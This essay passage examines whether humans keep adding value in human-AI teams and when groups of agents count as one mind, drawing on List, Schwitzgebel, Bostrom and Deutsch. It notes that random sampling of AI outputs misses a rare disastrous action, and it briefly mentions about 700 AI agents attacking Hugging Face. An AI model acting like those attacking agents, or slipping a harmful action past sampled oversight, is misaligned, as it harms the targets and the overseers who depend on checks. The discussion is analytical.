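Even a person who improves every answer may slow the work down too much to be worth including. If the human part of a job takes a fraction *h* of the original time, AI can make the whole job at most 1/*h* times as fast, however quickly it does the rest. With Licklider's 15 per cent, the limit is 6.7 times. For research to go a thousand times as fast, the human part of what was a 40-hour week would have to take less than two and a half minutes.

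Licklider described the same mismatch in 1960, when computers were too fast and costly to sit idle while one user thought. He proposed that many people share each machine. Today one person can direct many agents, which keeps the agents busy but leaves the person less attention for each one.

People don't have to approve every step, however. A client can set an architect's goals once and then look at the plans every month. People can also check only a sample of the work. If 1 per cent of an AI system's outputs have a certain fault, a person who can recognise it and examines 300 outputs at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty output, whether the system produced ten thousand outputs or ten billion. But 300 random checks would almost certainly miss a single disastrous action among a million harmless ones.

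Selective checking also requires people who can still judge the work. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that reliance on AI could erode people's skills, and that human review of AI-made knowledge could become obsolete. In that case, *c* would fall just as the AI's remaining mistakes became harder to spot.

People could stay useful for longer because they know things about their surroundings that an AI system may not. A nurse knows how a patient looked this morning, and a technician knows that an instrument has been giving odd readings. An AI system can't make up for missing information like this by thinking faster. But cameras, sensors and robots could supply much of it, so people's advantage depends on how much it costs for machines to observe and act.

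Setting goals is different, because people's authority to do it need not depend on skill. A customer may be a worse cook than the chef and still decide what to order. Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", which leaves open whether they would continue to. Evans and colleagues, who expect mixed "centaur" groups of people and agents, want people to stay involved partly because no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. That is a good reason to keep people in charge even if they make the system slower, but it doesn't imply that a company that keeps them will outperform one that doesn't.

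Some people's hope that brain-computer links would let humans keep up with AI is speculative. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues used brain implants to turn a paralysed woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, a remarkable result but well below the roughly 160 of ordinary conversation. To do more than restore lost abilities, a link would have to be faster than speech, reading and typing.

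A faster connection might still not help much. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, though their senses take in around a billion. If someone spends ten minutes reading a result and fifty minutes thinking about it, instant reading would make the whole task only 1.2 times as fast. To help more, the connection would have to speed up the thinking, or give the AI access to knowledge that people have but can't put into words. If it sped up the thinking by moving most of it into the machine, it would be unclear how much of the contribution was still human.

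### A test for a lasting contribution

An experiment could compare AI systems working alone with the same systems working with experts, on research problems whose results others can later check. Both groups would need the same deadline and the same total budget, including the experts' pay. The AI working alone should be free to buy measurements or run experiments, so that the teams with experts don't win merely because the organisers withheld information from the AI.

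A third group would replace each expert with a different AI model that had the same information and the same right to overrule the first model. In chess, a program eventually took over the human's job of choosing between programs, so the job was useful but didn't require a human. If the teams with experts beat both other groups, people would be adding something that neither more computing nor a second model could supply.

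One such win would show only who was ahead that year, as the 2005 tournament did. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, on problems hard enough to leave room for improvement. If the experts' lead held steady or grew while the AI working alone became many times more capable, that would be strong evidence of a lasting human contribution.

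## When a group would count as one mind, and as a new kind of mind

A team can outperform all of its members without being an agent, and it could be an agent without being conscious. An agent has beliefs and goals and acts on them. A conscious being has experiences, as a dog does and a chair presumably does not.

Ordinary groups can have some of these properties without the others. If a thousand people guess the weight of an ox, their average can be closer than nearly all the individual guesses, but the crowd isn't trying to do anything. A badly run company may pursue profit for decades while making worse decisions than its best manager would make alone. The test results for teams of AI agents therefore don't show whether any of those teams was a collective mind.

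### Why a consistent group must sometimes overrule its members

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group's views can differ from its members' views in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004). Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise. The judges vote as follows:

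| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for liability while a majority also rejects liability. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. To be consistent, the court has to go against the majority on at least one question. If it votes on the two conditions and derives the verdict from them, it finds the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. If it votes on the verdict instead, it has to deny either the contract or the breach, although two of the three judges accept each.

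Such conflicts needn't be rare. If each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the two conditions, a panel of three will contradict itself in this way about 9 per cent of the time. The figure approaches 25 per cent for a very large panel.

List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. Suppose a group must reach a consistent view on every question, whatever consistent views its members hold. No procedure can guarantee this while counting all members equally and deciding every question by the same rule, based only on the members' answers to that question. Real groups give up one of these requirements, for example by letting a chief executive decide.

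A group can adopt a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a company will launch a product if, and only if, there is demand for it, the company can afford it and the law allows it. Its three directors vote on each condition separately. Each director doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the launch. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company will launch the product if it follows its procedure.

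### Companies as agents

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) argues that some groups are literally agents. To count as an agent, List says, something must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes there to get it. Similarly, a company has accounts and forecasts that represent its situation, sales targets that represent its goals, and employees who act on both.

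List's main argument is that we can't explain what some groups do without treating them as agents. Economists predict a company's prices by assuming that it wants profit, and political scientists modelled the Cold War as a game between two states. If our best explanations need group agents, he thinks we have a provisional reason to believe in them, as we do with gravity. Disagreement among a group's members doesn't count against treating it as an agent. But the pedestrians on a street are not an agent, and neither are workers on strike, because we can explain a strike by what each worker wants.

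Critics reply that members can vote strategically. If the court votes on the two conditions, Judge 2 can prevent a finding of liability by pretending to doubt the contract, because only Judge 1 then votes that it was valid. Treating the court as a single agent would hide Judge 2's aim, which explains the result. This is a good reason to look inside groups, but it doesn't show that they aren't agents. Doctors sometimes have to look inside a person's brain to explain what that person did, and people are still agents.

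Whether groups are agents also matters for responsibility. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody as responsible as the harm seemed to warrant. List would hold the company itself responsible in such cases, and thinks the same could apply to AI systems that can make and follow moral judgements. He suggests that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system, or someone who legally represents it, can bear responsibility.

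He describes group agents as a special case of AI that runs on "social" rather than electronic hardware. Evans and colleagues also accept that companies and states act with an agency that no member fully controls, although they reject the idea of a single "meta-mind". If they are right about companies, a society of AI agents could contain many very large agents without becoming one mind.

### The argument that the United States is conscious

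Most philosophers who accept that groups can be agents don't think those agents have experiences. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that many of them should reconsider. Materialism here means that people are conscious because of how their physical parts are organised, not because they have souls. He suggests that the country might have its own experiences, in addition to those of its citizens.

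He begins with two invented species. The supersquid is an intelligent sea animal with a brain spread over a thousand tentacles, which communicate by light. It can detach the tentacles, send them across the sea and still think as one animal. The anthead looks like a woolly mammoth and has ten million insects in place of neurons. Antheads hold conversations, take jobs and enjoy Shakespeare, though no single insect understands any of this.

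Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist should accept that both species are conscious, since both behave much as we do. If so, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and its parts can be animals. Most materialists also believe rabbits are conscious, so a conscious being needn't be very clever. He argues that the United States has the features materialists usually consider important for consciousness. It responds to threats, pursues goals, monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau, and negotiates with other countries.

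He also compares the amount of communication within a brain and within the United States. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or about 10^14 in total. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, and an eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what those cells detect counts as information from other people, the country also has about 10^14 connections.

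That comparison is generous, because people use very little of what reaches their eyes. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human thought, the whole population would process about 3 billion bits per second. Schwitzgebel estimates that internet video alone carries a trillion bits per second. He points out that neurons also filter what they receive, and that mice, if they are conscious, have fewer than 100 million neurons. So the amount of communication probably can't settle whether a group is conscious, and the dispute is mainly about how a conscious system has to be organised.

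### Ways to resist the argument

One answer is that consciousness requires tight integration, meaning that the parts of a system constantly and quickly affect one another. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness depends on fast, synchronised activity of a kind found only inside the head. List similarly argues that companies are agents but not conscious, because consciousness occurs only in systems with massive internal feedback, like that in a mammal's cortex. He finds nothing like it in companies or conventional computers.

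Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine planet-sized aliens whose thoughts take hours to pass from one part to another. If they otherwise thought much as we do, he sees no principled reason to deny that they were conscious. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that all possible minds need fast integration. It is a weaker challenge to List, whose claim is empirical and rests on what neuroscientists know about brains. But that evidence comes from animals, so it can't show which features of a brain are essential to consciousness and which merely happen to accompany it on Earth.

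A different answer is that no conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam assumed this about beings that feel pain. In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory, when one integrated system contains another, only the more integrated of the two is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that a big and complex enough election could then become more integrated than a voter's brain. The one extra postal ballot that took it past that threshold would make all the voters unconscious, without changing anything they said or did.

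David Chalmers raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that a country's abilities come mostly from its citizens and only slightly from the connections between them. If two tiny people sat in an anthead's hump and controlled it by talking to each other, their intelligence and conversation would explain everything it did, so there would be little reason to believe in a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit also relies on specialised parts of its brain, such as those that detect a snake, and that 300 million people exchange far more information than two.

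Materialists can also deny that the aliens or the rabbits are conscious. They could require neurons, but then an alien without them might talk about its feelings and have none. They could require language, but that would exclude dogs and human babies, and the United States arguably uses language when it threatens or reassures other countries. Another reply, *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) by François Kammerer, proposes a further restriction on which groups qualify as conscious. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel answers that the restriction looks ad hoc and may not exclude every real group.

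He admits he isn't sure whether he has given a reason to believe the country is conscious or only a challenge to materialists. The argument works better as a challenge, because it assumes that having the features materialists usually mention is enough for consciousness. Those features come from rival theories, and nobody has shown that any set of them is sufficient.

### AI agents that share weights or memory

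A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to what it reads. Copies with the same weights have the same abilities and tendencies, but they don't automatically know what the others are doing. Copies of one model can work for rival companies at the same time and pursue opposite goals. If copies also share a memory, each can use what the others have learned.

The table shows what each view implies about whether the group itself would be an agent or be conscious.

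| View | Same weights, no contact | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| List's conditions for agency | not one agent | one agent, if the group also has goals and acts on them |
| Schwitzgebel's version of materialism | not conscious | possibly conscious, if the group is also flexible and monitors itself |
| Consciousness needs tight integration | not conscious | not conscious, unless the agents affect one another about as densely as parts of a brain |
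| Conscious beings can't contain others | not conscious | possibly conscious, but only if the agents themselves are not |
| Consciousness needs neurons | not conscious | not conscious |

Sharing both weights and memory would make the discursive dilemma less common, because agents with the same tendencies and the same information would usually give the same answers. The group could then be a single agent without holding any view that its members reject. Copies of a model might become one agent because they have few differences to reconcile, unlike the members of a company, whose different opinions have to be combined through rules. The copies would still have to coordinate, because identical machines working separately are not one agent.

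By the same standard, the roughly 700 AI agents that attacked Hugging Face may have been more like workers on strike than like a company. The attack would be evidence of a group agent if it had kept the same aim and plan while individual agents dropped out and were replaced, as a company's projects continue when its staff changes.

Whether a group is conscious is harder to judge. Agents that occasionally consult a shared memory are less integrated than the parts of a brain. If consciousness requires integration, a group is more likely to be conscious within one data centre than across a planet, because signals between its members take less time to travel. Chalmers's suggestion oddly implies that better agents could weaken the case for a group mind, because more of the group's ability would come from its members. Millions of simple agents achieving something together would therefore be better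 evidence of a group mind than a few brilliant agents doing so.

### Whether there are kinds of mind above ours

A group could be a single mind of a familiar kind, only larger or faster. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the quality of a mind is different from its speed or size. Elephants have bigger brains than people but can't do algebra, so the amount of brain tissue doesn't explain the difference. People with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes, although they are otherwise normal. Particular abilities therefore seem to need particular circuits. There may be valuable abilities that no human has the circuits for, and a machine might have them without using more computing power than a brain.

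The physicist David Deutsch disagrees. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that anyone can explain. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives his reply that if our only limits are speed and memory, computers can remove them, as pencil and paper already do. On this view there is one threshold, which people have crossed and chimpanzees haven't, and an AI system that crossed it would be the same kind of thinker as a person.

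On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel objected to Deutsch that many adults struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, so it is hard to believe that they could invent the theory of quantum computing. These adults may lack training or interest rather than capacity, but nobody has shown that this is true of all of them.

A deeper problem is that someone can follow the steps of a calculation without understanding it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* notes that a young child could learn to carry out every basic operation of a computer with no idea what any of it was for. Deutsch's argument requires that there be no levels of understanding beyond ours, which doesn't follow from people's ability to reproduce any computation by hand. But Bostrom hasn't shown that such levels exist. The examples of elephants and amusia show that minds can lack abilities we have, but not that we lack any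 important ones.

### Three meanings of "qualitatively new"

People who predict a qualitatively new kind of mind could mean at least three things. The table applies each meaning to a company, a market and a system of AI agents.

| Meaning | Company | Market | System of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does what no number of people could do with unlimited time | no | no | no, for anything it computes |
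| Nobody can follow its reasoning, even when someone explains it | no | it has no single line of reasoning | possible, but not shown |
| It has goals that no member has | sometimes | no | possible |

The unlimited-time standard is too strict to be useful. With unlimited time, people could do anything that a company or market made up of people can do, and they could also carry out an AI system's calculations by hand. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second. A person doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to match one second of the chip's work, and eight billion people would need about a day and a half if they divided the work perfectly. The standard would be more interesting if people had to discover the method for themselves, but nobody can run an experiment that gives them unlimited time.

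Testing whether people can follow an explanation is easier. No single employee understands a whole airliner, but each part has someone who can explain it to a colleague. A market price has no comparable explanation, because it results from many traders acting for their own reasons. AI may produce harder cases. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. People can therefore know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why.

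But a proof can be hard to follow just because it is long. At ten seconds a line, one reader would need about 317 years to read a proof of a billion lines, even if every line were simple. A short argument that no expert could grasp after years of good teaching would be qualitatively new. Researchers could look for one by having an AI system teach experts a result, then testing whether they can apply it to new cases and find errors planted in the argument. If the experts kept failing while other AI systems learned from the same lessons, that would be evidence for Bostrom's view, but not proof, because the lessons might suit machines better than people.

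Having goals that no member has is the least demanding of the three meanings. The company with three reluctant directors pursues a project that none of them wants. A market doesn't meet even this standard, because it only combines its traders' decisions into prices and has no goals of its own. A system of AI agents could meet the standard through rules like the company's. If List is right, people have lived alongside group agents for centuries, so a system of AI agents wouldn't be a new kind of mind just because it was a group agent.

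A group agent without human members would still be new in one important way. List points out that a company can act only through its members, whereas AI systems can run with little or no human involvement. A company that sets out to do something terrible needs employees to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, resign or tell the police. A company staffed entirely by AI agents would lack this check unless its developers had trained the agents to refuse too.
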